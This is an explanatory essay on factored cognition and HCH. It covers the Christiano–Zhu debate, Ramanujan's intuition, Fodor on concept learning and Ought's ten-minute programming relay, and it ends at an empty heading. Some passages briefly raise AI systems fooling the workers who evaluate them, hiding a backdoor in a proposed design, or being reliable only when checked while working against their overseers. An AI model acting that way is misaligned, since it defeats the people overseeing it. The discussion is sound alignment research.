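In the top row, the ten-minute workers do about two working days of useful work and the others do two working years, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. Most of the ten-minute workers would contribute almost nothing, since the first 69 do half of all the useful work the chain will ever do.

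Better explanations can raise the limit. Students now learn in a year what the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century took decades to find, so r can become very small once people understand a subject well. But during exploratory work, the summary has to include many results that will turn out not to matter.

### Does every worker have to learn everything?

The ceiling depends on each worker reading the whole summary. Christiano replied to Zhu that workers should split up the knowledge as well as the work. A group might use the theory that reality is the one object satisfying constraints A and B. One person would be responsible for representing A and another for B, so no one would need to have the whole theory in her head.

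This works surprisingly well for the finished version of Hessian-free optimization. Suppose one page has the note "procedure #4 solves equation #3 using only operation #5", and another has "operation #5 takes little computation". A worker who sees both can conclude that solving the equation takes little computation, even if she has never heard of a Hessian. The operation itself needs little mathematics. She finds two gradients, subtracts one from the other and divides by a small number. Someone who knows only arithmetic can even estimate a slope. To find the slope of x² at 3, she calculates (3.001² − 3²)/0.001 and gets 6.001, which is close to the exact answer, 6.

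The workers would have more trouble when the method went wrong. If the loss is x² − y², Newton's step leads to the point (0, 0), although the loss keeps falling without limit as y moves away from zero. Martens dealt with this by replacing the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and by limiting the size of each step. A worker who reads only that procedure #4 returned a bad step has no particular reason to suspect the curvature. Her successors could try the procedure on hundreds of small cases and notice that every failure involves a negative number, but somebody would have to think of looking for a pattern.

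How much extra work it takes to split up a theory also depends on how its parts interact. Suppose a theory must satisfy 60 constraints, each of which takes up all of one worker's attention, and a random change has an even chance of satisfying any one of them. If workers can satisfy each constraint without disturbing the others, they need about 120 tries. If every change randomly resets which constraints are satisfied, they have to find a candidate that satisfies all 60 at once, which takes about 2⁶⁰ tries, more than a billion billion. Someone who understood how the constraints fit together could avoid most of the bad candidates.

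Christiano thought a brute-force search could replace creative insight, perhaps using candidates like those a human would propose. He was mainly concerned about security, since a powerful search might find an answer that fools the workers who evaluate it. But unless the human proposals narrow the search a great deal, the group still has to try every string of symbols.

### Wide state

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that even a week would be enough. He could easily imagine a scientist spending the whole week digesting the work so far and then being replaced by another who does the same. In the model, s would then equal T even for workers who live a week, and Zhu would have conceded too early.

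His reason was that many searches have a "wide" state, meaning that they depend on where the searcher is now, where she has already been, and her earlier judgements about where to go next. The simplex algorithm is an exception. It finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints by moving from corner to corner of the region they allow, and everything it needs to continue fits into one table of numbers. A worker could carry out a single step and hand over the table. But the commenter suspected that people usually already understand searches with such a compact state well, and that the interesting problems in science and engineering are different.

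He used the search for a good move in a game to explain what might get lost. If the possible lines of play are independent, a separate worker can examine each one and report to the worker above her. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would fit this arrangement, because its neural network learned only between games, so every worker could receive the same copy. But one could imagine a better program that also learned while choosing a move. What it learned from one line of play would then change how it evaluated the others, so the workers on different lines would need to communicate.

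Christiano replied that a worker who needs the result of another branch can have the tree run that whole branch again. This is wasteful, but amplification doesn't require anyone to run the full tree. In a tree where every question splits into two and the second branch always reruns the first, each level triples the work instead of doubling it. With 20 levels, the bottom has about 3.5 billion pieces instead of about a million.

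The reply seems right about the overhead of links between branches, but it is less convincing about the width of the state. When a branch runs again, it sends the same answer as before, and the worker who asked must still be able to read and understand that answer in the time she has. Christiano again proposed spreading the information over many workers, and he acknowledged that whether this would work was an open question.

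### Can workers distribute anything that people can formalise?

Christiano wanted an example of information that people couldn't compress or spread out in this way. He asked whether modern science had developed any kind of understanding that many short-lived people couldn't share well enough to answer the questions a long-lived person could. Yudkowsky had suggested calculus in an earlier conversation. Christiano responded that nothing people can formalise could be an example, because formal representations are easy to distribute. In his view, intuition is a shortcut to conclusions that would take a long time to reach by formal steps, and amplification is good at replacing a shortcut with a lot of explicit work.

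Calculus partly supports his view. In 1684 Gottfried Leibniz published rules such as d(xy) = x dy + y dx. A worker who knows algebra and has been told that d(x²) = 2x dx can apply this rule to x · x² without picturing a curve or knowing what a slope is. She gets x · 2x dx + x² dx, or 3x² dx.

Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass made it rigorous. Until then, they relied on their own judgement about when to trust its rules. Short-lived workers can easily share a concept once somebody has formalised it, but an inventor has to work with it before that, when it may be only a few examples and a hunch. Christiano's claim is therefore more persuasive about using Hessian-free optimization than about inventing it.

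Formalisation doesn't remove Zhu's worry about human transistors either. The worker who found 3x² dx understood every step she took but didn't know what the result was for. Under a lenient standard, a worker is not a transistor if she understands her own question and can defend her answer. A stricter standard also requires her to know what the answer is for, and nearly everyone in a factored system fails it because the system is designed to hide the big picture. Yudkowsky's concern calls for the stricter standard, since a worker can't object to a harmful project if she doesn't know she is part of it.

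Christiano recognised a version of this problem. Workers who only manipulate a hypothesis formally may not notice that it does more than predict the data, for instance that it contains a process with its own aims. He hoped they could catch this by dividing up the task of understanding what such a process was thinking.

### Skills that small questions can't reach

Christiano credited the researcher Wei Dai with a tight argument that some human abilities cannot be decomposed. A person who learns a skill stores a good algorithm for it in the connections of her brain. She may be able to use that algorithm only when she receives the kind of input she had while learning. In that case, small questions about pieces of the task would never trigger it.

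A radiologist who has looked at 50,000 chest X-rays can often tell at a glance that something is wrong. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades of grey contains eight million bits. If each worker may see only 100 bits, it takes 80,000 workers to see the whole image. Even if they were all copies of the radiologist, her training would be useless, because none of them would see anything that looked like an X-ray. Christiano thought science might be similar, because a scientist may have to hold an entire hypothesis in her head before her training can help.

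He accepted that amplification couldn't recover such a skill except by rebuilding it from scratch, but replied that it didn't have to. If the skill depends on facts about the world, the system can collect data and work out how to respond to them. The important question is whether HCH could become arbitrarily sophisticated in the limit. The test is whether a tree of people like her could still learn to do the task if she had never trained for it.

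This is a good answer for the radiologist. The images and the patients' later diagnoses are on record, so workers without medical training could look for features that predict disease. It is harder to say what the equivalent record would be for a mathematician's sense of which problems are worth trying, especially for someone like Srinivasa Ramanujan.

Yudkowsky had also questioned whether a system improves without limit just because it runs for longer. He described a neural network that plays Go somewhat better when it has more time. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds of computation, let it continue from there, and repeat. But if the original network stops improving after a certain number of rounds, jumping ahead won't get past that limit, and the procedure includes no check on whether the moves are getting better. AlphaGo avoided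 this problem because the rules of Go determine who has won.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Mathematics offers some support for this, because a proof can mark success as clearly as a win does in Go. But there is no comparable test of whether a question is worth asking or a new definition will be fruitful, and researchers doing open-ended work have to make such judgements long before they have anything to prove.

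### The prediction and what came of it

Both sides hoped to rely on more than intuitions. Rohin Shah, who summarised the dispute in his *Alignment Newsletter*, suspected that many important tasks would be hard to decompose, but he was optimistic that experiments could settle the question. Christiano wrote in the comments that he thought there was a good chance people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, in a way that looked fair and didn't turn them into human transistors. If so, he expected good demonstrations within about one to two years.

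He didn't expect anyone to carry out a hard task in full. Either machine learning would do part of the work, once the technology was strong enough, or people would use an interactive procedure in which an ordinary person answers some of the subquestions without splitting them up. A sceptic can then challenge any of these answers, and the team has to show how short-lived workers would have produced it.

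This is a reasonable way to save labour, but it would be a weak test of invention. Suppose a team working on Hessian-free optimization writes the subquestion "Can we solve this equation without storing the table?" The sceptic can demand that workers derive the answer in ten-minute pieces, but would find it much harder to challenge the subquestion. The subquestion contains most of the idea, and the team could easily have written it because they already knew the method. A fairer test would use a problem that nobody on the team had seen solved. Another test would keep each worker's time fixed and add more and more workers. Their progress should level off if Zhu is right, but continue slowly if the problem is only inefficiency.

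Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano said he thought not. He reported reasonable progress on some physics problems, which he considered easier than Hessian-free optimization but with basically the same difficulties. He was happy with the progress overall, though it had been much slower than he had hoped. He said he didn't regard Hessian-free optimization as one of the harder cases, and that enough success with the physics problems would satisfy the spirit of his prediction.

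The missed deadline counts against the idea that people can pick up this way of working with moderate training. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because a project can run late for many other reasons. Christiano said that he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, and that others should draw different conclusions. He invited the reader to check again after another year and to count it as further evidence against him if even the easy cases didn't look much better.

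## Ramanujan's intuition and whether a tree of workers could match it

Christiano thought of intuition as a shortcut that a tree of workers can replace with many explicit steps. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) is a hard case for this view. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations and usually without proofs, and mathematicians have since shown nearly all to be correct. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asked whether HCH could know everything an AI system would know if it reasoned as Ramanujan did.

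Zhu accepted that explicit verbal reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results but doubted that it could generate them. He knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. He also saw no reason to expect explicit verbal reasoning to reproduce the intuitions of any later mathematician, so his question doesn't depend on Ramanujan being unique.

### What the tree would have to know

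Zhu took his standard from Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a tree of workers is universal if it knows everything that any reasoner it examines knows, as long as the reasoner isn't too large. Christiano wanted this property for safety. If an AI system proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor and knows the backdoor will work, people relying on the tree want it to know that too.

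One can learn what the tree believes by asking it, but a program may be unable to answer questions, so one has to infer its beliefs from its behavior. For example, a chess program may play as if a pawn were worth three moves. Christiano counts every belief that a reasonable method of inference would ascribe to the program, which makes the standard demanding.

Suppose the tree gives a conjecture a 30% chance of being true, and a program that reasons like Ramanujan gives it 90%. The tree "epistemically dominates" the program only if someone who learned both figures would still say 30%, because she trusts the tree to have taken account of whatever led the program to 90%. In symbols, the condition is

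𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

where X is any bounded quantity, 𝔼 is this person's own expectation, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are those of the tree and the program, and Φ is any simple fact about the two. Whatever she learns about their beliefs, her best estimate of X is the one she expects the tree to give.

No single tree can dominate every program, so the tree has to grow with the program. Christiano hoped that, for some constant k, a tree with a budget of kN could dominate one with a budget of N. In his idealised version, the size of the tree depends on how complex the program is, but the workers get no help from the program. In the practical version, they can use it as a hint. This makes a large difference for research, because workers who can inspect the program only have to understand its discoveries instead of making them themselves.

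### The house-number puzzle

Zhu's main example is a story about a puzzle. Bhavana, an Indian mathematics magazine, traces the puzzle to the December 1914 issue of *The Strand Magazine*, where a villager at an inn describes a friend's house in the Belgian town of Louvain. In Quanta Magazine's modern version (2016), a street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The task is to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right.

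P. C. Mahalanobis, a fellow student at Cambridge, solved the puzzle in a few minutes by trial and error, and then read it out to Ramanujan, who was cooking lunch. Ramanujan went on stirring the pan and dictated a continued fraction, whose successive terms gave the answers for longer and longer streets. He said it had been clear at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He had then asked himself which one, and the answer had come to him. (Mahalanobis told this from memory and had forgotten the details of the puzzle. He placed the street in Paris.)

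Call the number of houses n and the special house x. The numbers to its left add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. If the two totals are equal, then

x² = n(n + 1)/2

Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This has the form p² − 2q² = 1, which is a case of Pell's equation. Dividing by q² gives (p/q)² = 2 + 1/q², so p/q must be slightly larger than √2, and very close to it when q is large. The continued fraction of √2 supplies such fractions:

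√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting the continued fraction off at successive points gives the convergents 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second one, starting with 3/2, solves the equation, with 2n + 1 as the numerator and 2x as the denominator.

| Convergent of √2 | Houses in the street (n) | Special house (x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
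| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3,363/2,378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Only the street with 288 houses is the right length, so the answer is house 204. The house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706.

Nobody knows which continued fraction Ramanujan dictated, because several work. The blog Flying Colours Maths gets the same answers from the one for √8. The mathematician John Butcher, in *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, guesses that Ramanujan had in mind

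3 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)))

Its successive values are 3/1, 17/6, 99/35 and 577/204, so the house number appears directly as the denominator.

### Splitting up the puzzle

The crudest way to factor the puzzle is to give each of the 451 possible street lengths, from 50 to 500 houses, to a different worker. The worker who gets n = 100 calculates 100 × 101/2 = 5,050, sees that it lies between 71² and 72², and reports failure. The worker who gets n = 288 finds 41,616, which is 204². Each worker needs only one number and a short instruction, and doesn't have to know that the problem is about houses. But this works only because the puzzle sets an upper limit. The tenth street that has such a house contains 11,309,768 houses, so reaching it would take more than 11 million checks.

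A worker could save most of that labour by finding a pattern in the solutions. To do so, she must see several of them together, and the 451 workers would give her just one. Somebody has to ask about streets with fewer than 50 houses, although the puzzle excludes them. Given the list 1, 8, 49, 288, she may notice that each number is about six times the one before. Six times 8 is 48, which is 1 too small, and six times 49 is 294, which is 6 too large. If she also subtracts the solution before that and adds 2, she gets both right:

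n′ = 6n − m + 2

where m is the solution before n. Other rules would also fit four numbers, so she needs to test hers on a new case. It predicts 1,681 as the next solution, and another worker can confirm that. Starting from 1 and 8, the rule reaches the tenth street in eight steps. However, she has no explanation of why it works or proof that it always will.

To recognise the continued fraction, a worker must see the equation p² − 2q² = 1 and know, or work out, that good approximations to √2 will solve it. This step contains the concept, because it turns an exact question about whole numbers into one about approximating an irrational number. The steps before it are school algebra, and those after it are simple addition and division. The rule for the next street is a smaller discovery, a useful regularity that doesn't connect the puzzle to anything else.

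A tree of workers wouldn't have to invent this concept today. Indian mathematicians had studied such equations since Brahmagupta in the seventh century. If one worker asked "What do we know about p² − 2q² = 1?", another could find the answer in a textbook, although the chapter might take longer to understand than her turn allows. So the puzzle mainly tests whether workers can find an existing concept that fits, and Ramanujan's original results are a better test of invention.

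### Checking a result and finding it

The difference between verification and generation is much larger for some of those results. In 1914, Ramanujan published a series for 1/π:

1/π = (2√2/9801) × Σ (4k)!(1103 + 26390k) / ((k!)⁴ × 396⁴ᵏ)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first term alone gives π ≈ 3.14159273, which is correct to six decimal places, and each further term adds about eight more. A worker with a calculator can test the first term in a minute, but nobody published a proof until the 1980s.

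Suppose the workers in a tree already know the general shape of Ramanujan's series and need only the constants 9801, 1103, 26390 and 396. There are about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose four whole numbers with those numbers of digits, but once a worker has picked the first and last, the known digits of π determine the other two. That leaves 8.1 million pairs to try. At ten minutes each, they would take about 154 years of work, which is very little for a large tree. Finding the shape would be harder. Ramanujan got it from the theory of modular equations, so the workers would have to learn that theory or invent a replacement.

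Zhu supports his claim about verification by noting that mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's results. But those mathematicians were not short-lived workers. Bruce Berndt spent about two decades working through the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before he came to Cambridge. Finding a proof takes creativity even when someone else has supplied the claim. The historical record shows that explicit reasoning can verify the results, but not that people can do all of that reasoning in ten-minute pieces.

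Workers can check an existing proof more easily. For example, if a street of n houses has a special house x, then a street of 3n + 4x + 1 houses has a special house 2n + 3x + 1. With n = 8 and x = 6, this gives a street of 49 houses whose special house is 35. A worker who knows school algebra can substitute the new expressions into x² = n(n + 1)/2, expand both sides and confirm that the new pair is always a solution.

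### Was Ramanujan's thinking different in kind?

One reader thought the story of sudden flashes was exaggerated. He expected an experienced mathematician could see the reduction to Pell's equation in about 60 seconds, and would then almost instantly think of continued fractions, which were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. People who spend hundreds or thousands of hours on one area of mathematics learn to see such connections quickly.

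The same reader cited the story of taxi number 1729. Hardy called the number dull, and Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Berndt says that Ramanujan had recorded this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step of his mathematics and that nothing simply "came to" him. If he is right, a shared workspace could have matched the reply, because a worker who looked up 1729 would have found the note.

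This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't remove Zhu's doubt. If Ramanujan resembled other great mathematicians, the problem is how a tree could match any of them. The tree would still need a source for the thousands of hours, and a worker with fifteen minutes can't supply them.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, goes further and denies that intuition is a separate way of thinking. In his account, people call a result intuitive when they can't explain how they reached it. Someone who immediately feels that a conjecture is true will call this intuition until she finds a proof, and then cite the proof, even though it wasn't what convinced her. Most steps in ordinary thinking are hidden too. People can't observe how their brains get from 5 × 8 to 40 or work out where a ball will land.

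Harth describes these hidden operations as primitives in a person's mental library. A programmer may have a primitive that returns 1,024 for 2¹⁰, while other people have to double 2 nine times. Ramanujan had primitives that suggested solutions to whole classes of problems. Factored cognition can't split a primitive into smaller questions, because the person who has it can't report what happens inside it. A tree must therefore either rely on the primitives its workers already have or help them acquire new ones.

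Harth thinks the second option mostly fails because new primitives come from talent and long experience. A skill that takes 10,000 hours to acquire would take 40,000 fifteen-minute turns, but if 40,000 different workers take one turn each, none of them acquires it. A tree can start with experts, but it can't expand their libraries much. Christiano's reply about skills locked in a trained brain applies here too, since the tree can use any other procedure that works. The 451 workers found house 204 without knowing about continued fractions, but nobody has said what other procedure would find the series for 1/π.

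### Learning from the reasoner itself

Another reply to Zhu was that HCH could study the Ramanujan-like program, work out how and why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that it would be easy. Workers might have to understand an opaque algorithm and develop new theory to explain it. For example, they might first need a good account of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved.

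Under Christiano's target, a tree can use only k times as many steps as the program. If k is 3 and the program takes a million steps, the tree gets three million. If the number of steps needed to understand a program grows with the square of its length, the tree needs a trillion. The commenter thought this number could grow faster than any fixed power of the length, in which case no constant k would be enough.

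Christiano had recognised a version of this problem in what he called alien reasoning. He described a program that makes forecasts by finding a large table of numbers that satisfies certain constraints. There is an argument for why the table should reflect the facts, but finding the argument might be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people could follow might be much longer. He also expected that some good methods have no clean argument for them. He therefore wanted the tree to learn from a method's record of success, and then look for the simplest interpretation of its inner workings that explains the record.

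In a later discussion, Christiano applied this to Ramanujan. If workers have verified many theorems that his intuition suggested, they can reasonably trust it on the next one. They have a further obligation only if the intuition reflects other facts that nobody can verify. A reader objected that workers can't tell from such a record whether a process is always right or is right only when people can check, because both hypotheses predict the same record. If the workers start out thinking the first is three times as likely as the second, they will still think so after a thousand successful checks. Christiano replied that a process of the second kind would probably be catastrophic only if it was actively working against the people who trusted it.

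Ramanujan himself provides an innocent example. In 1913 he told Hardy that he had a formula for the number of primes below x, and that its error would stay small however large x became. The formula closely matched the tables available at the time, but his claim about the error is false.

Trusting a reliable source also does little for open-ended research. Workers who had learned to trust Ramanujan could use all his theorems, but they would still depend on him for the next one. They would know that his concepts had produced true statements without having the concepts themselves. They could do more if they reconstructed his method, but nobody has been able to bound how much work that would take.

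### Can people build a new concept from old ones?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that nobody learns new concepts. If he was right, a tree of workers could never form one either, at least by proposing and testing ideas. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) set out several versions of his argument and reply to them.

Fodor thought that learning a concept could only mean forming and testing hypotheses about it. Suppose someone in an experiment is learning which objects count as "daxes", and the right answer is anything green or triangular. To test this hypothesis, she must be able to think of things as green or triangular. But then she already has the concept, and the experiment only teaches her that it goes with the word "dax". In 1975 Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the one she already thinks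 in. In 1981 he argued that most concepts with a one-word name, including CARBURETOR, have no simpler concepts as parts and so must be innate, though he admitted he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he held that people can't learn even complex concepts, such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR.

Rule and Piantadosi first reply that the human mind can in principle carry out any computation, so it has no expressive power left to gain, and learning a concept must consist of something else. Real minds also have limited memory. A mind that can combine only five symbols at once can't express an idea that needs six, but if it names each of two three-symbol combinations, it can express the idea with two symbols. Fodor accepted that practical limits could matter in this way, but he considered them theoretically uninteresting and asked about minds with unlimited resources. These limits are the main problem for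 factored cognition.

In a tree, a worker with a small context is like the mind that can hold five symbols, and a pointer to a definition is like a new name. Once someone has defined "continued fraction", later workers can use the phrase in thoughts that would otherwise be too long for them. But somebody has to choose which combinations to name. With 20 symbols there are 8,000 three-symbol sequences, and few of them will be useful. Some computer models name pieces that recur in the solutions to earlier problems. This helps when people have already solved many similar problems, which is less common early in exploratory research.

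Fodor's 1981 argument also assumes that most concepts have no internal structure. Rule and Piantadosi answer that concepts may be made of simpler computations even if they aren't made of simpler concepts. A computer, for example, stores the letter A as a string of bits, none of which is a letter. This fits Harth's account, since people may be unable to define a concept because its parts are too low-level to put into words. That would be a difficulty for factored cognition, because workers can pass on only what they can write down.

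Their third reply replaces the question of whether someone possesses a concept with the question of how much she possesses it. They define the degree of possession of a concept c as

T(c) − R(c)

where T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept, and R(c) is the amount the learner must still get from outside to pick it out. Their illustration uses the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can produce the book, but the typist has to supply nearly every bit. A program with 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, needs only about 57 bits, enough to press them in the right order. Both programs can express the same texts, but the second possesses far more of this one.

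The same distinction applies to the house-number puzzle. A continued fraction cut off after a few steps is a series of additions and divisions, so workers who know arithmetic can express it from the start. In this sense, a tree can reach any concept if its workers can follow instructions. But the workers still have to find the continued fraction among everything else they could write. Ramanujan needed very little information to select it, while a beginner might need a whole chapter.

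Rule and Piantadosi mostly discuss learners, who can often get the missing information from a teacher or a book. Nobody yet has the concept an inventor is looking for, so the inventor has to get the information from data or search. If it takes 40 bits to pick out an idea, there are about a trillion candidates. Workers who can test only finished ideas would try about half of them on average. With questions that each ruled out half of the remaining candidates, they would need only 40. Verification therefore helps workers generate ideas to the extent that they can recognise a partly correct one.

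The house-number puzzle offers plenty of this kind of help. A worker with the list of solutions might try dividing the length of each street by its house number. She would get 8/6 = 1.333, 49/35 = 1.4, 288/204 = 1.412 and 1,681/1,189 = 1.414, and might well recognise √2. She would then have most of the concept without Ramanujan's intuition, as long as someone had shown her all four solutions together.

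## Passing a problem along a chain of people: Ought's relay and a laboratory experiment

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers write programs in relay. Each volunteer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed notes and code to someone who had never seen any of it. The relay was purely iterative, with no tree of subquestions.

Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on the amplification paper with Christiano, proposed the game. In his version, the first player receives an email containing a problem and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player receives. He suggested a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to form two other cubes, 384³ and 405³. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes, counting itself. Shlegeris had no strategy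 for this and didn't expect to get far in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours.

He imagined that the first player might think of approaches A, B and C and put a stack of tasks at the top of the email. Each later player would investigate one approach and summarise how promising it looked, and someone would then read the summaries and pursue the best approach. If the stack ran out, the next player would write down the lessons so far and start again.

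A fast way to solve the cubes problem is to write the digits of each cube in ascending order and use the result as a label. All three cubes above become 01234566, so a program only has to look for five cubes that share a label. It finds the answer, 5027³ or 127,035,954,683, after checking fewer than 10,000 cubes. An obvious alternative, rearranging the digits of each cube and testing the results, is much slower because a twelve-digit number can have up to about 120 million different arrangements. The faster method requires only a small reframing, from "which rearrangements of this number are cubes?" to "which cubes have the same digits?" Until a player thinks of it, the stack may contain only ways to rearrange digits faster. Once a player does, they can explain it in a sentence, and the next player can write the program.

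Shlegeris wanted to know how much the ten-minute limit would slow people down, and how the slowdown would change with the length of a turn. He thought turns of ten seconds would be hopeless and turns of two weeks fairly easy. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah predicted that the cubes problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He intuitively thought a relay would never solve it unless one player could do the whole thing in ten minutes, though he admitted this ignored any clever strategies the players might develop. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, but could imagine the fifth player ignoring the first four and working out the answer alone.

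### What 48 hours of work produced

Ben Goldhaber ran the experiment, with input from Owain Evans and the rest of the Ought team. Players shared a Google document for notes and an editor for code. The first player saw only the problem. The chain ended when a player found the right answer, which Project Euler checks automatically. Ought expected one of its players working alone to need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem.

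The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four, working for a combined 48 hours. That is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, but the players spread them unevenly. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The other 15 received at most 50 minutes of work each, which might not have been enough for one person working alone either, so the players' failure to solve them is weak evidence against the relay.

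In the best case, the relay took 30 minutes to solve a problem that would take one person an estimated 27. In the worst case, it spent 410 minutes on a problem that one person might finish in 80, and didn't solve it. Four of the problems show how much the results varied.

| Problem | Contributions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Significant progress, but no solution |
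| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Substantial progress, but no solution |

The task in Prize Strings is to count the different attendance records a pupil can have over 30 days without being late more than once or absent three days in a row. A player can solve it by keeping six running totals, one for each combination of late arrivals so far (none or one) and current run of absences (none, one or two days), and updating them day by day. A player can describe this method in two sentences, and a successor who reads them needs little else. The players built quickly on each other's work.

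The answer to A Scoop of Blancmange is an area, given to eight decimal places, and the players' answer was off by one in the last place. Project Euler reports only whether an answer is correct, so they couldn't tell whether they had a rounding problem or the wrong method. One person working alone would have had the same difficulty, but she would have remembered how confident she was in each step. A player near the end of the chain had to judge a dozen other people's steps from their notes.

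### A bug that outlived 41 players

The longest chain failed at least partly because of one line of code. The problem asks how many pandigital step numbers there are below 10⁴⁰. In a step number, such as 45656, neighbouring digits always differ by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program used a row of flags to record which digits had appeared in a number, and one line wrongly left the flag for the first digit switched off. The mistake was still there when the last player stopped.

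The mistake was easy to miss because it didn't affect most long numbers. If the first digit appeared again later, the program switched its flag on then. The final count would have been too low but plausible.

A small test would have exposed the bug. The only ten-digit number that qualifies is 9876543210. Its 9 appears only at the start, so a program with the bug would reject it and report that there were no such numbers. A player who had worked out by hand that there was one would have known something was wrong.

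This test can be split into self-contained pieces. One worker can list the ten-digit numbers by hand while another runs the program, and neither needs to understand the code. But somebody has to decide to test the code. Each player who received a long program that seemed nearly finished had ten minutes to understand it or extend it, and neither choice leads naturally to a test on an easy case.

### What made a turn useful

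One player later compared taking part to returning to their own project after a long break. For some problems, ten minutes was enough to understand the question, follow the solution so far and add something. For others, the player found a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole turn, leaving no time even to rephrase the problem for the next person.

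This player felt most productive when a predecessor had left a specific task. On one problem about prime numbers, the task was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and required no knowledge of the full problem. Finding a bug, by contrast, often meant understanding both the problem and the code.

In early rounds, some players also began to label contributions with square brackets or strike them through, to show others what to read and what to skip. Goldhaber concluded that better software would have let a player hide everything the next person didn't need, perhaps in a collapsible outline. He also came to think that people should decide what a subtask will return before they hand it over. In the cubes problem, "write a function that takes a number and returns its digits in ascending order" is a good subtask by this standard, but "look into rearrangements"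 isn't, because the recipient has to work out what would count as an answer.

On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the notes became so messy that players spent some of their turns only tidying them and writing down next steps. A reader of Ought's results wondered whether every few turns a player should get explicit instructions to do only this. The players of at least one problem had already written this idea into their document.

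Tidying the notes saves time overall once they are long. Suppose that reading them takes eight minutes of every ten-minute turn. The next ten players then have 20 useful minutes between them. If three of the ten instead spend their turns cutting the reading time to three minutes, the other seven have 49 useful minutes. But whoever tidies must also read the notes, which may take up her whole turn, so it is best to start tidying before it seems necessary.

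### How much the relay can tell us

Goldhaber didn't think the results settled much about factored cognition. The groups found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software. Most players worked on only a few problems, so they had little chance to learn the game. Ought had made no rigorous comparison, so it concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. A better experiment would have given some of the same problems to similar people working alone, with the same total time.

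A chain also differs from the tree that Ought was more interested in. In the relay, every player inherited the whole document, while a worker in a tree receives one subquestion and can ignore the rest. This may have made the relay harder, because players spent so many turns reading. But it was easier in another way, since every player could see the original problem and switch to a better approach if they noticed one.

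Project Euler problems are also much more constrained than research. Somebody has already solved each of them, so players know that a solution exists and probably doesn't need a very long computation. The question never changes, and a website confirms the answer. Players needed mathematical insight mostly to find a known technique that fitted. None of the published examples includes a new concept, and there was little reason to expect one.

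### Wentworth's reading

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, was much harsher about the experiment in 2022. He thought anyone who had worked at a company of more than a dozen people would have predicted its failure. He warned that he was giving his one-sided intuitions, and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, and that people spent their turns catching up, repeated each other's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one in most cases, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

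If so, some of the relay's successes weren't successes for factored cognition. But Wentworth's account can apply to three problems at most, since the relay solved only four and the players of Prize Strings built on each other's work. It also doesn't fit the other participant's account, in which a clear next step often made a turn useful. Wentworth's account describes the long, messy chains better than the short ones.

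Most of Wentworth's case rests on examples from ordinary business. A business owner who needs a contract has a rough idea of what she wants but knows no law, while her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually produce a better one. He had seen the same thing in technology companies, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer and an engineer working together. People have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries, and he knew of no general method that does so.

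Steven Byrnes made a similar point from his experience in engineering. A team of ten can design a better device than any one member could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with largely overlapping knowledge. He thought replacing them with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project. In his last job, he often worked on the algorithms, the laser and the customer's requirements at once, although he wasn't the best person at any of them. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser was a different algorithm, and sometimes the customer didn't need quite what everyone had thought. Someone asked only to find a better laser would have been unlikely to reframe the problem in these ways.

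### Replies to Wentworth

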